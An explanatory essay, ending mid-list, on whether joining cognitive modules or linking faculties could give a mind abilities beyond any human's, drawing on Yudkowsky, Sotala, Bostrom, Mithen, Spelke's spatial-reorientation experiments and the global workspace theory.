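# Could joining several cognitive modules produce abilities no human mind has?

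## What the claim says and how it could be tested

A mind or machine is modular to the extent that separate parts of it handle separate kinds of information. The human brain is partly modular, with distinct systems for sight, movement and speech. Current AI systems are also partly modular. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026) points out that they are now more than a single model, since they come with tools and can sometimes call on other AI systems.

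Some writers on AI and the mind think that combining modules could give a system abilities that no single person has. Such a system might join several specialised ways of perceiving and modelling the world, or run several streams of thought at once. Some critics hold that humans are already universal thinkers, able in principle to follow any thought. Others hold that one sufficiently general learner would reach the same abilities without combining modules.

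### Three forms of the claim

In its most direct form, the claim is that a system could have faculties humans lack. Humans have dedicated machinery for some kinds of information but not for others. A person recognises a friend's face instantly but has to work through long division step by step. A system could have a module for something humans can only reason about slowly (one suggestion is a sense for program code), and it would notice at once what people must work out or never work out.

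Another form of the claim requires only new links between existing faculties. Someone looking at a crowd can see the heads and knows how to count, but still can't tell the exact number at a glance. If counting could draw directly on vision, the number might be as easy to see as the colour of a coat. Proponents expect a system with enough links of this kind to have abilities that none of its faculties has alone.

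A stream of thought is one line of attention and reasoning that runs in sequence. People seem to manage only one demanding stream at a time, and the many-streams claim is that a single machine mind might run a great many. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI company Google DeepMind, allows that a single superintelligence could consist of millions of instances that act in parallel. It is hard to say whether those instances would form one mind or many separate ones. The report avoids the question by setting the threshold for superintelligence above what large groups of human experts can do, but the many-streams claim depends on the answer because it is about one mind.

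### Modules, modalities and the human baseline

Here, a module is any part of a mind or machine specialised for one kind of information, wherever it sits and whether it arose through design, evolution or learning. Examples include a region of the visual cortex, a chess program, and a group of units inside a neural network that came to handle grammar during training. The term "modality" is narrower and means a channel of perception together with the processing that extracts stable features from it. An example is a microphone combined with a system that recognises the same voice in a quiet room and on a noisy street; the microphone alone would not qualify.

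The human baseline is what a single unaided person can do in practice. Burnell and colleagues propose giving people the same tasks as the AI system under the same conditions, with the same instructions, response format and access to tools. The people tested should be a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, and the system is scored by the share of the sample it outperforms. This works well for testing whether a system is as good as most people, but the claim about modules is that *no* person can do something, so the system must be compared with the best performer alive. Burnell and colleagues warn that even a system at the 99th percentile on everything would call for further scrutiny, since no practical sample is likely to capture the full range of human ability, and the uncertainty around a sample's maximum is difficult to quantify. For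 many tasks, the best available baseline is the performance of known champions, if there are any.

Genewein and colleagues observe that people become more capable as their technology improves, so a threshold based on human performance keeps moving. At the extreme, humans could match a superintelligence on any task by building one and asking it. Genewein and colleagues therefore set the threshold at what tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts could do if they worked on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010.

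A single unaided person is a far lower bar than a group or a person with tools. It is arguably also an unfair one, since a machine with a built-in calculator keeps its calculator while the person gives theirs up. Still, anyone who claims that a system can do what no human mind can is comparing it with a single unaided person. A comparison with groups or with people who use tools needs its own name, because a system could well pass one comparison and fail the other. For example, *Human ≠ AGI* (2020) argues that an imagined agent combining the abilities of all people and all computer programs would on average outperform any person, but perhaps not humanity as a whole.

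### Why a single scale misleads

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that intelligences cannot all be placed on one line. Discussions of AI often assume such a line, with narrow systems such as chess programs near the bottom, artificial general intelligence (AGI) roughly level with humans, and superintelligence above. Chilson and Schwitzgebel build on a critique by another philosopher, Susan Schneider, and treat intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. There are a great many possible goals and environments. To reduce performance across them to one number, someone must sort the tasks into types, decide how much each type counts and choose a formula for combining the scores, and equally plausible choices yield very different numbers.

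An example with invented scores shows how the weighting of tasks can change which mind ranks higher. Suppose a machine scores 100 at proving theorems and 20 at judging the mood of a room, while a person scores 50 at both. If the two tasks count equally, the machine averages 60 and the person 50. If the second task counts twice, the machine's average drops to about 47, below the person's, even though their scores on each task are the same.

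If the machine had outscored the person on both tasks, it would have ranked higher under every weighting. The ranking depends on the weighting when abilities are uneven, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect that unevenness to last. They call the typical human pattern of ability "familiar intelligence" and predict that AI will be "strange intelligence": superhuman in some domains, subhuman in others, and prone to mixing surprising insight with errors few people would make, even within one domain. An image classifier that mistakes a strawberry for a toy poodle has a blind spot, but optical illusions show that people have blind spots too, and nobody concludes from an illusion that humans lack general intelligence.

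Genewein and colleagues still use a single number as their reference point, the Legg-Hutter score, which averages an agent's performance over all computable tasks and gives simpler tasks more weight. Chilson and Schwitzgebel would presumably call that weighting one arbitrary choice among many. The dispute has limited bearing on testing, because nobody can run all computable tasks in a laboratory, and Genewein and colleagues grant that a real system's profile on real tasks may well be jagged.

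A new module may raise one ability above that of every human and leave a dozen others unchanged, so the resulting system has to be compared with humans one ability at a time rather than judged "above human level" as a whole. Burnell and colleagues do something close to this with their "cognitive profile", which scores a system separately on ten faculties such as perception, memory and reasoning.

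### Three meanings of "qualitatively new"

People who call the same ability "qualitatively new" may mean different things. They may mean that the joined system has it but none of its components has it alone. They may mean that no single person has it in practice, even if someone could manage it with unlimited time. Or they may mean that it is impossible for humans even in principle, however much time they had.

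An ability can be new relative to a system's parts without being new relative to humans. For example, a machine could have two cameras, each facing a different coin, and report whether the coins show different sides. You can't tell from either camera's image alone, so the ability is new relative to the parts, but any child who sees both coins can do the same.

A chatbot with its own calculating program can produce a hundred digits of pi in a moment. Humans cannot calculate those digits in their heads, as Chilson and Schwitzgebel remark, so this ability is new relative to humans. But the calculating program could already do this without the chatbot, which adds nothing to the ability. The feat is also not impossible for humans in principle, because a patient person with enough paper could calculate the digits.

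A clear example of impossibility in principle is harder to find. Chilson and Schwitzgebel also mention that humans cannot detect electrical fields in water. More thinking would not change that, because a faint field leaves no trace in an unaided person's senses. A robot with one electric-field sensor can therefore do something that no unaided human ever could, without joining any modules. But a person with a meter could detect the field too, because they lacked only an input. A stronger case would be a thought that no human could follow even with every relevant measurement, unlimited paper and unlimited time. Those who hold that humans are universal thinkers deny that such thoughts exist, and experiments can hardly settle the matter because they cannot give anyone unlimited time.

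### Two coins and one bit

The two coins are also the simplest case of synergy, which is information about a target that several sources provide together and none provides alone. Information theory defines this exactly using mutual information, which is how much learning a source reduces one's uncertainty about the target. It is measured in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin flip.

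Call the coins A and B, both fair and independent of each other, and let D be the answer to the question whether they differ. There are four equally likely outcomes, and the coins differ in two of them, so D starts out exactly as uncertain as a coin flip. Now suppose that the module watching A reports heads. Two outcomes remain, heads-heads and heads-tails, and they are equally likely. The coins differ in one and match in the other, so the odds have not moved. The same holds if A is tails, and the same holds for B. Only someone who has both reports knows the answer, and that person knows it for certain:

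I(A; D) = 0 bits  
I(B; D) = 0 bits  
I(A, B; D) = 1 bit

Gutknecht, Wibral and Makkeh (2020), in *Bits and Pieces*, use this case to introduce a general scheme. It divides the information that two sources give about a target into four portions: what only the first provides, what only the second provides, what both provide alike, and what only the pair provides. Researchers have long disputed how to measure these portions, but the answer for the coins is not in dispute. *Quantifying synergistic mutual information* (2012) explains that if neither source alone gives any information about the target, none can be unique or shared, so the whole bit must be synergy.

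Joining sources does not always have this effect. *Broadcast Channel Cooperative Gain* (2025) contrasts the same example with one in which both sources see the same bit and the target is that bit. Each source then carries the full answer, so the second adds nothing. The effect depends on the question as well as the sources. If the question for the two-coin machine is what coin A shows, the module watching A can answer without help.

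Synergy describes where information lies, so finding it does not show that a team outperforms an individual. Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, looked for synergy in groups of ten AI agents, which are running instances of a language model that take steps towards a goal. Each agent proposed a whole number, the numbers had to add up to a hidden target, and the group learned only whether its total was too high or too low. Riedl found synergy between the agents but expressly did not try to show that a team outperforms a single agent on this task. A team probably would not, because a single agent choosing the whole total could halve the range of possibilities with each guess.

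### Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

Bostrom (2014) divides minds that greatly exceed human ones into three kinds in *Superintelligence*. A speed superintelligence does all that a human intellect can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose overall performance vastly exceeds that of any current system. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter in kind. New faculties and new links, if they worked as hoped, would fall under quality superintelligence. Many streams look more like the collective kind, where the advantage may be illusory. *Superintelligence 5*, a set of reading-group notes on the book, suggests that a comparable speed intelligence can do anything a collective can, at least as well, partly because it uses fewer resources for communication between its parts.

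### The best member, then the best human

To allow for that possibility, a fair test compares the joined system with its best single module, giving both the same total computation, and then compares the joined system with the best human.

Whether a combination shows a gain can depend on which member it is compared with. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments in which people worked with AI systems. The combinations did better than people alone by 0.64 on Hedges' g, which expresses a difference in standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two alone by 0.23. In one experiment, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 69%. The combination beat people by 14 points but fell 4 points short of the AI. In a parallel task with pictures of birds,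 people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the combination 90%, a gain over both.

In nearly all of these experiments, a person made the final decision with advice from an AI, so the averages provide little evidence about modules inside one machine. Vaccaro and colleagues also included only studies that reported a score for each partner alone. They note that this excludes tasks that one or both partners cannot perform alone, and the two-coin task is one of these.

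Equal computation matters because two modules usually use more computation than one. If the best single module catches up when given twice the time or twice as many attempts, the extra computation produced most of the gain. In the coin example, a module that sees only coin A guesses right half the time however long it runs, while the joined system is always right, so the gain comes from joining. Nobody can equalise computation this way inside a brain, so evidence from people can only come from a weaker comparison with the best single sense or faculty.

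The coin machine beats its own parts but only ties with the best human. The chatbot with a calculator beats every unaided person at digits of pi but only ties with its own calculator. The kind of ability proponents have in mind would have to beat both the system's parts and the best human. Before comparing the system with a human, testers have to decide what information the human gets. Giving the person the same readings as the machine limits the comparison to thinking. If the person has only their own eyes and ears, the test also compares sensing, and a machine with an exotic sensor will win however simple its reasoning.

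## The argument from new faculties: senses and modules that humans lack

Proponents of new faculties start their argument from the fact that the brain has dedicated circuits for recognising faces but none for long division.

1. Within its own domain, specialised processing beats general reasoning.
2. Evolution gave humans specialised modules only for problems that their ancestors faced.
3. A designed mind could have modules for other domains.
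4. Such a mind would do easily what humans do badly or cannot do at all.

The AI researcher Kaj Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, defends the first step. In the general case, a problem has infinitely many candidate solutions, and a system that isn't predisposed to process the information in the right way gets lost among them. A specialised system does better because it exploits regularities in its domain. In one of many examples from computer science, nobody knows a fast method for finding the longest route through an arbitrary road network without visiting a junction twice, but the problem is easy if every road is one-way and no route ever loops back.

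"Specialised" has an unusually broad meaning here. Following the evolutionary psychologists Clark Barrett and Robert Kurzban, Sotala defines a module's domain by the form of the information it handles and the operations it performs on that information. The rule that leads from "if A then B" and "A" to "B" applies to both weather and taxes, but it counts as specialised because it works only on if-then statements. This definition makes the first step easier to accept, but it also blurs the contrast the step depends on, because if a rule of logic is a specialised module, general reasoning may be a collection of modules too.

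The second step comes from evolutionary theory. In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2002) observes that evolution builds complex machinery only through small changes that each bring an advantage. Modern humans have existed for perhaps 50,000 to 100,000 years, which he thinks is long enough to adjust existing traits but hardly long enough to build a complex new faculty. Our ancestors didn't write software, so they were not selected for skill at it.

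But modules can do work that evolution never selected them for. Yudkowsky himself cites evidence that the circuits for recognising faces also help people acquire fine visual expertise in general, and people learn to recognise a vast number of things that none of their ancestors saw. The second step therefore supports a limit on the modules humans start with more clearly than a limit on what those modules can come to do.

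### A sense for program code

Yudkowsky's main example of a faculty humans lack is a sense for program code, which he calls a "codic cortex" by analogy with the visual cortex. He calls the stable features that a modality extracts "invariants". His manuscript dates from 2002 and appeared in print in 2007.

Yudkowsky's example is colour vision. A reddish object in bluish light can send the eye the same mixture of wavelengths as a bluish object in reddish light, yet people mostly see each object as having a constant colour. He takes his explanation from the psychologist Roger Shepard. Natural surfaces differ from one another in roughly five to seven independent ways, so an eye built to tell them all apart would need more than three colour channels. Natural light varies in only three ways, according to measurements under 622 conditions of weather and time of day, so the three channels humans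 have are just enough to correct for it.

For code, the corresponding question is which features a mind would have to extract to see two different programs as the same. Yudkowsky's test case is two programs for the Fibonacci sequence (0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on), in which each number is the sum of the previous two. The recursive program finds the nth number by calling itself to find the two before it, and those calls do the same until they reach 0 or 1. The iterative program starts with the pair (0, 1), replaces (a, b) with (b, a + b) n times, and returns the first number of the pair.

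A person can prove that the programs agree. Let F(n) be the nth number, counting from F(0) = 0. After k rounds, the iterative program holds the pair (F(k), F(k+1)). This is true at the start, and each round turns the pair into (F(k+1), F(k) + F(k+1)), which is (F(k+1), F(k+2)). After n rounds the first number is therefore F(n), which is the recursive program's answer.

That proof is step-by-step reasoning. Yudkowsky wants a modality that would perceive that the two programs compute the same function, much as people see that a chess pawn tipped to the left and then to the right is the same pawn. People also see that the pawn has tipped, and a useful code sense would likewise have to show how the programs differ. For n = 30, the iterative program takes 30 rounds, while the recursive one makes about 2.7 million calls. Many computer scientists would call them two algorithms for one function.

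The Fibonacci pair is too easy to serve as a comparison with humans, because it is a textbook example and many programmers will recognise both versions at a glance. Long, unfamiliar programs would make a better test. No procedure can decide for every pair of programs whether they do the same thing, but Yudkowsky does not ask for one. He would take it as a sign of bad design if a code modality worked equally well on all possible programs. In human vision, only the light-sensitive cells at the front can handle any pattern of light, and every later stage relies on the world producing orderly images. A code modality would likewise rely on the order in the programs it usually processes, and could fail badly on strange ones.

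In a mailing-list message titled *What is a codic cortex?*, Yudkowsky (2000) had already described how such a sense might work. A human reads code line by line, works out what each line should do, and soon loses track of the code unless the program is very small. A mind with a code modality would take in the whole program at once, up to the limits of its working memory. It would notice a missing safety check as directly as a human sees the edge of a knife. It might run each line on about a hundred typical inputs and a thousand random ones to get a rough picture of the line's behaviour.

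The module would only perceive code, and the rest of the mind would write it. Yudkowsky writes that a true modality is helpless by itself, so he denies that Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov, had a chess sense. Deep Blue worked without any larger mind around it. It also searched through positions by brute force and never detected patterns across its own search.

Nobody has worked out the design. The forum post *Sensory modality for code* attempts it by analogy with a camera system for robot football, which discards the robots' texture and passes on only their positions. The equivalent for code would replace groups of lines with boxes labelled by what they do, then group those boxes into larger ones. The post does not solve the labelling, which is the central part of the proposal. As in the Fibonacci problem, the system would have to separate what a piece of code does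 from how someone wrote it.

### The blind painter

Yudkowsky compares a human programmer to a blind painter who lacks even a visual cortex and must paint one pixel at a time. He blames this handicap for the fragility of software, in which one small mistake can crash an entire program. He predicts that an AI with a sensory modality for code might beat humans at programming before it matched them in general intelligence.

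Brain studies offer some evidence that humans have no code module. Ivanova, Srikant and colleagues (2020), in *Comprehension of computer code relies primarily on domain-general executive brain regions*, scanned people while they predicted the output of short programs or solved the same problems written in ordinary sentences. This comparison separates reading code from thinking about what the code describes. Twenty-four people read Python, and 19 read ScratchJr, a picture-based language for young children. In both groups, code activated the "multiple demand" system more strongly than sentences did. The frontal and parietal regions in this system handle many kinds of difficult task, and none was specialized for code.

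Most of the Python readers had only a few years' experience with the language, and Ivanova and colleagues acknowledge that a specialised region might develop in professionals. Liu, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Computer code comprehension shares neural resources with formal logical inference*, tested programmers with an average of 11 years' experience and found that they still relied on a frontal and parietal network also used for formal logic. *Computer programmers show distinct, expertise-dependent brain responses to violations* reports that programmers' brain responses to errors in the form and meaning of code vary with expertise, but this is some way short of a new sense.

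Liu and Bedny (2025), in *Learning to Program "Recycles" Preexisting Frontoparietal Population Codes of Logical Algorithms*, scanned 22 students before and after their first Python course. Before the course, plain English descriptions of programs engaged the students' reasoning network, and the patterns of activity there differed between "for" loops, which repeat an instruction, and "if" conditions, which make an instruction depend on a test. The students seem to have learned to program by reusing circuits they already had.

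This fits Yudkowsky's claim that humans program without a dedicated module, but it is harder to reconcile with his description of them as strangers to the world of code. Bedny told OneNeuro (2025), a Johns Hopkins University outlet, that people might be born with the capacity to program. Both could be right, since a faculty borrowed for programming can be usable but clumsy. The people in Ivanova and colleagues' study were proficient, yet they answered only 85% of the short Python problems correctly and 79% of those in ScratchJr. Some of their mistakes may have come from the sums and word puzzles in the programs rather than from the code.

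Yudkowsky's prediction is hard to assess because it was about what would happen if someone built an AI a code sense by hand. AI systems have become strong programmers through general training on text and code, without anyone building them such a sense. Their success therefore does not confirm his explanation, although training may have produced a learned module with a similar function.

Researchers now test language models on something close to the Fibonacci task. *LLMs are Brittle to Simple Code Transformations* (2025) found that simple rewrites of a program could cause models to make mistakes. In *SCRBench* (2026), models judged 4,500 pairs of original and altered programs. The weaker models became less accurate as the number of alterations grew, while the stronger ones were almost always right. Even the high scores do not show that a model can tell what each alteration did, because the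 task requires only a yes-or-no answer.

They are even weaker evidence of whether the model perceived the answer or reasoned its way to it. *Evaluating Language Models on Cross-Language Code Functional Equivalence* (2026) instructs its nine models to reason about the programs' behaviour and not to rely on superficial similarity. This is sensible for a benchmark, but it encourages the deliberation that a code sense would make unnecessary. A better test of Yudkowsky's idea would limit the time or computation per pair of programs and check whether accuracy held up.

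### A module that designs modules

Sotala treats new senses as a special case of new mental modules, and suggests that a mind able to modify itself could design them for any domain that human faculties suit poorly, not only code. He thinks such a mind might eventually outperform biological minds in every domain, even on hardware no better than theirs.

Sotala gives special weight to a module that designs modules. Improving this designer helps with every module it goes on to build, which could include a better designer, whereas improving a module for faces helps only with faces. The total improvement depends on whether later gains are as large as earlier ones. If each redesign made the designer 10% better, it would be about 2.6 times as good after ten rounds. If the first gain were 10% and each later gain were half the size of the one before, it would level off about 21% above where it started.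 Sotala gives no reason to expect one pattern over the other. Yudkowsky, who takes self-improvement very seriously, also declines to assume steady exponential growth in its early stages.

Another difficulty is that a mind must discover the regularities of an unfamiliar domain before it has a module for that domain. In the colour example, three channels suffice only because natural light varies in three ways, and people had to measure the light to learn this. Evolution reached the same design through a very long period of trial and error. The quality of a mind's new faculties will therefore depend heavily on how good it already is at general learning.

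Yudkowsky doesn't believe that combining specialised systems would produce a general mind. He suspects that such systems cannot reach humanlike performance even in most single domains, because human performance draws on many shared subsystems. He thinks a code modality would be valuable as part of a mind that could already form concepts and deliberate.

### Children, patients and other animals

Nobody has built a mind with a designed extra sense of this kind, so defenders argue by analogy. One analogy draws on psychologist Susan Carey's account of how children learn numbers. Two-year-olds understand the word "one" but no other number. They learn "two" six to nine months later and "three" some months after that, and soon afterwards they grasp counting in general. An otherwise intelligent adult who never got that far could not think mathematically, and much of science would be out of reach.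 Perhaps humans are in the two-year-old's position with respect to some other concept.

Neurologists have described people who lack one ability and keep the rest. Dyslexia makes reading and spelling difficult for people at every level of intelligence. People with neglect lose awareness of part of their visual field. The neurologist V. S. Ramachandran and the writer Sandra Blakeslee describe a patient with neglect who saw the reflection of a pen that was on her neglected left side. She knew what a mirror was, but when asked to take the pen she insisted it was behind the glass and tried to reach through.

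Patients with anosognosia are blind or have a paralysed arm and cannot believe it. They invent explanations for bumping into furniture, though their reasoning is otherwise intact. This may be the most suggestive case for the argument, because it means a mind can have a gap without noticing it. Humans' sense that their own minds lack nothing would then be poor evidence that this is true.

The third comparison is with other animals. Bostrom says humans think abstractly, communicate complex thoughts and accumulate culture far better than any other species. It seems unlikely that any number of chimpanzees would ever produce a proof in geometry. If a modest rearrangement of an ape's brain made whole new kinds of thought possible, another rearrangement might do the same for a human brain. *Superintelligence 5* suggests researching this by listing the talents that humans could feasibly have but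 lack, and working out what people with those talents could achieve.

### From losing a part to adding one

The patients show that an ability can depend on a particular part of the brain, but it doesn't follow that adding a part would create a new ability. Yudkowsky himself uses the heart as an example of a part the body can't work without, yet we wouldn't expect a second heart to give a person new abilities.

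A deficit does not even prove that the damaged part was a module for the lost ability. Ivanova and colleagues point out that damage to certain parietal regions appears to impair people's grasp of number, although brain scans do not show those regions to be selective for number. Writing is too recent for evolution to have built a reading module, so dyslexia, a selective difficulty with reading, cannot be the loss of an evolved one. If fluent readers do have a reading module, they acquired it by learning. Some abilities also survive the loss of the faculty they seem to depend on. Blind people, for example, have become accomplished geometers.

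The analogy with children is an even weaker argument for new modules, because no one adds a module to a child's mind. *Children use algorithm induction to discover patterns in data* considers whether children learn to count through program induction, a general capacity to infer a procedure from examples. If they do, children who cannot yet count should already have that capacity. Fractions seem to involve reuse too. *Developmental Changes in Nonsymbolic and Symbolic Fractions Processing*, a 2025 brain-imaging study, found that second-graders could compare ratios shown without written numbers before any lessons on fractions. Fifth-graders, who had had those lessons, used similar brain regions for written fractions, so they apparently gained a new kind of thought by using systems they already had.

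Comparing humans with other animals doesn't isolate the effect of new faculties, because brain size and culture changed too. Yudkowsky reports that in the human line, brain size relative to body size tripled over about five million years, and the prefrontal region doubled again relative to that expected for a primate with such a large brain, a sixfold increase in all. The gap between humans and chimpanzees may therefore come from new faculties or from more of much the same tissue. Bostrom's list also includes the accumulation of culture, which groups partly achieve together. A person who grew up with no culture at all would be a fairer match for the chimpanzee, and would presumably look much less impressive.

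Defenders have a good reply that relies on evolutionary history instead of the inference from damage. In that history, parts were added and new abilities followed. Eyes evolved independently in many species, and each may have begun as a single light-sensitive spot on the skin. Later layers of processing built on earlier ones, and animals came to see edges, movement and objects. Every faculty that humans have was once absent from their ancestors. It would be a remarkable coincidence if evolution had supplied every useful faculty by the time humans appeared. Experiments that give people or animals an extra sense can test this reply directly.

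This reply is fair but limited, since it does not identify the missing faculties or indicate how much any of them would add. It also does not rule out that general learning could produce the same abilities without those faculties, as when students learn to program using brain circuits for logic.

A light-sensitive spot helps an animal only if the signal can change what the animal does, and each later layer in the history of the eye was useful because something else in the nervous system could use its output. Yudkowsky's remark that a modality is helpless by itself applies here too. A mind with a perfect code sense that it couldn't use in its planning would program no better than before, so any new ability would come partly from the connections between the new sense and the rest of the mind.

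## The argument from linking: abilities that appear when faculties share information

Two minds with the same faculties could differ in what they can think if the faculties share information in one mind and work separately in the other. Some proponents think this kind of sharing has already produced new kinds of thought once, when mental systems that used to work separately began to work together, and that this is largely why humans became so different from other animals.

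If this argument is right, adding more links between faculties may produce further abilities. People can't count a crowd at a glance, which suggests that the connections in human minds are still incomplete. A mind with ten faculties has 45 possible links between pairs of them, and nobody has shown that evolution supplied all the useful ones.

### Mithen's three intelligences

The archaeologist Steven Mithen gives the best-known historical version of the argument in *The Prehistory of the Mind* (1996). He thinks earlier humans such as the Neanderthals had a social intelligence for dealing with one another, a technical intelligence for making things, and a natural-history intelligence for understanding animals, plants and landscapes. Each was well developed, but information rarely passed between them. Modern humans joined the three, which Mithen calls "cognitive fluidity". He dates its full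 arrival to between about 60,000 and 30,000 years ago and attributes much of the change to language, which people had used for social life and began to use for sharing information about tools and animals too.

Mithen begins his evidence with the Neanderthals, who worked stone with great skill and hunted large animals, yet seem to have made almost no tools from bone, antler or ivory, and few weapons designed for one kind of prey. He argues that they thought about animal parts with their natural-history intelligence, which their toolmaking could not draw on. Later people made specialised hunting weapons from antler, which required both technical and natural-history knowledge. They also made beads and pendants, which use technical skill for a social purpose. His most striking example is the lion-man from Hohlenstein-Stadel cave in southern Germany, a figure with a human body and a lion's head,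 carved from mammoth ivory about 40,000 years ago. Its maker had to combine ideas about people and animals, and then carve the result.

The main archaeological objection is about timing. McBrearty and Brooks (2000), in *The Revolution That Wasn't*, argue that bone tools, pigments, specialised hunting and long-distance trade appeared in Africa tens of thousands of years earlier than in Europe. These practices appeared at different places and times, which looks more like slow accumulation than a sudden joining of faculties. The gap between Neanderthals and modern humans has also narrowed. Soressi, McPherron and colleagues (2013), in *Neandertals Made the First Specialized Bone Tools in Europe*, describe hide-working tools that Neanderthals made from deer ribs.

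Mithen could reply that the modules joined earlier and more gradually, but his account would then predict less about what archaeologists should find. Artefacts are also poor evidence of how a mind is organised, because a larger population, in which inventions spread and survive their inventors, could leave much the same record without any new mental link.

### Language as the link

The psychologist Elizabeth Spelke's version is easier to test because it is about living people. *Précis of What Babies Know* (Spelke, 2024) argues that infants have at least six systems of "core knowledge", for places, objects, agents, social beings, number and geometry. Where researchers have tested these systems in other animals, the systems work in the same ways. Something else must therefore explain why only humans build mathematics on them.

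Spelke (2013) thinks symbols, and above all language, link the mind's separate systems. Towards the end of their first year, infants begin to combine their representations of objects, actions and visual forms into knowledge of *kinds* of object, which prepares them to learn about tools. Four-year-olds combine these kinds with their core sense of number to arrive at the natural numbers. If this is right, the children who suddenly grasp counting have gained a link between systems they already had.

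Hermer-Vazquez, Spelke and Katsnelson (1999) argue in *Sources of Flexibility in Human Cognition* that language suits this role because its words refer to things from every domain and its grammar joins words without regard to domain. The phrase "left of the blue wall" combines a direction with a colour, although the systems that handle directions and colours may have no direct connection.

### The room with one blue wall

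The phrase comes from the experiment that gave this theory its main support. Imagine a rectangular white room with something hidden in one corner. You turn around with your eyes closed until you have lost your bearings, and then look for it. The shape of the room still helps, since you may remember that the corner had a long wall on its left and a short wall on its right. But the diagonally opposite corner fits that description too. If one of the short walls is blue, its colour also rules out two corners, and only one corner fits both cues:

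Shape alone: 4 corners reduced to 2 (1 bit)  
Colour alone: 4 corners reduced to 2 (1 bit)  
Shape and colour: 4 corners reduced to 1 (2 bits)

Unlike the two coins, the cues together give only the sum of the information each gives alone. Even so, a searcher who could be right only half the time with one cue can be right every time with both.

In 1986 the psychologist Ken Cheng found that disoriented rats divided their searches about equally between the two corners that matched the room's shape, even when the corners smelled different. In a later study, toddlers aged 18 to 24 months did the same in a room with a blue wall. Adults went straight to the correct corner.

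Hermer-Vazquez and colleagues tested whether the adults were relying on language. Sixteen students watched an experimenter hide a ring of keys in a room of about 1.9 by 1.2 metres, turned around at least ten times with their eyes closed, and pointed to where they thought the keys were. In some trials they repeated a recording of newspaper articles aloud as they heard it. This task, called verbal shadowing, is meant to keep the language system busy. The students usually picked the correct corner when they weren't shadowing, but while shadowing they chose it and the opposite corner about equally often, much as rats and toddlers do.

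To test whether any demanding second task would have that effect, another 16 students clapped along to a rhythm that kept changing. They did worse than when they weren't clapping, but still chose the correct corner more often than the opposite one and did better than people who had repeated speech.

People still noticed the wall while shadowing. When the experimenters hid a sticker directly behind a blue or white panel, so that colour alone identified the place, 11 of 12 people found it while repeating speech. In another test, where an object lay to the left or right of one of the panels, people who were shadowing tended to remember the side but chose the blue and white panels equally often. They seemed to have both pieces of information but to be unable to combine them.

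### Combining cues without language

Hermer-Vazquez and colleagues tried to show that clapping was at least as demanding as repeating speech by giving people a visual search task. But each group had only five people, which is too few to establish that the two tasks are equally hard.

The instructions may have mattered as well. The original students had heard only that something would happen and that they should try to notice it. Ratliff and Newcombe (2005), in *Human Spatial Reorientation using Dual Task Paradigms*, repeated the experiment with the same vague instructions. Shadowing again made people less accurate, but they still used the blue wall more than chance would predict. When Ratliff and Newcombe explained the task clearly and allowed one practice trial, shadowing no longer made a significant difference.

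They then replaced shadowing with a spatial task. Sixteen students pictured a block letter and mentally went round its corners, saying "yes" or "no" to a question such as whether each corner was at the top or bottom. Their search performance fell to the level seen in the all-white room, below that of people repeating speech. Saying "yes" and "no" takes very little language, so the task probably interfered by tying up spatial thinking. *Is language necessary for human spatial reorientation?* (Ratliff and Newcombe, 2008) also reports that neither task stopped people from using the blue wall in a larger room. *Dual-Task Interference in Spatial Reorientation* adds that people did about equally well whether they repeated meaningful prose or nonsense syllables, which is hard to explain if repeating speech interfered by tying up grammar.

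People with little language offer another test. *Two Fields Are Better Than One* (Twyman, Nardi and Newcombe, 2013) describes a study in which people with global aphasia, a severe loss of language, did as well as anyone else. But they had spoken for years before losing language, so it may have helped them develop the ability earlier. Toddlers avoid this problem because they have not yet learned much language, and from 18 months they can use a coloured wall if the room is somewhat larger than the original one. Deaf adults in Nicaragua who had grown up without a structured sign language chose the correct corner 67.5% of the time, against 25% by chance. They did less well than younger deaf people who had learned such a language, but they also struggled with another spatial task that involved no disorientation.

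Chickens, pigeons, monkeys, fish, mice and ants can also use features such as a coloured wall to find their way. Most of these animals had long training, and defenders of the language account reply that language lets people combine cues without training. Lee, Austen and colleagues therefore tested nine rats without extensive training in *Distinct and combined responses to environmental geometry and features* (2020). In a rectangular arena with one striped wall, the rats tended to prefer the correct corner to the opposite one, though the result was only borderline significant. Chicks relied on shape alone.

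The rats may have managed this without anything like the thought "left of the stripes". If the arena's shape attracts a rat to two corners and the stripes attract it to two, it will spend the most time at the corner that has both attractions. These attractions can't single out one corner in a square arena, because all its corners have the same shape. In one, the rats went to the striped side if they had found food on that side, but couldn't tell its left corner from its right.

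Language seems more relevant to this harder problem. Hermer-Vazquez had earlier tested children aged five to seven in a square room with one red wall. Those who used the words "left" and "right" in their own speech were better at finding the object, even after she allowed for age and other abilities. Yet mice can learn to pick out a single corner in a similar setting with repeated rewards. Language may be a fast, general way of joining information, but it is not the only way. *More than language is needed to represent and combine different core knowledge* (Krøjgaard, Sonne and Kingo, 2024) makes a similar objection to Spelke's wider theory.

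The rats' habits also suggest that a missing link between faculties can be useful. Snow, falling leaves and changing light alter how a landscape looks, but usually not its shape. A lost animal that ignores colour will sometimes miss a good clue, but it will be misled less often. A designer who linked every faculty to every other would also have to deal with misleading clues.

### The global workspace

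If language isn't the only link, something else has to carry information between faculties. The best-known candidate is the global workspace, a shared channel of limited capacity through which a specialised process can share selected information with all the others.

The idea came from AI. In Scientific American's *Building Intelligent Machines Helps Us Learn How Our Brain Works*, the journalist George Musser traces it to the computer scientist Oliver Selfridge, who proposed an image-recognition system called Pandemonium in the 1950s. Selfridge pictured its modules as demons shrieking for attention. Allen Newell, another early AI researcher, preferred the image of mathematicians who gather around a blackboard to solve a problem together. In the 1980s Bernard Baars turned these ideas into a theory of human consciousness. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Jean-Pierre Changeux later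 worked out what brain wiring might implement it. In their version, the process runs as follows:

1. The modules work mostly independently.
2. About every tenth of a second, they compete for the workspace. A module's signal is stronger when, for example, what it detects closely matches what it expects.
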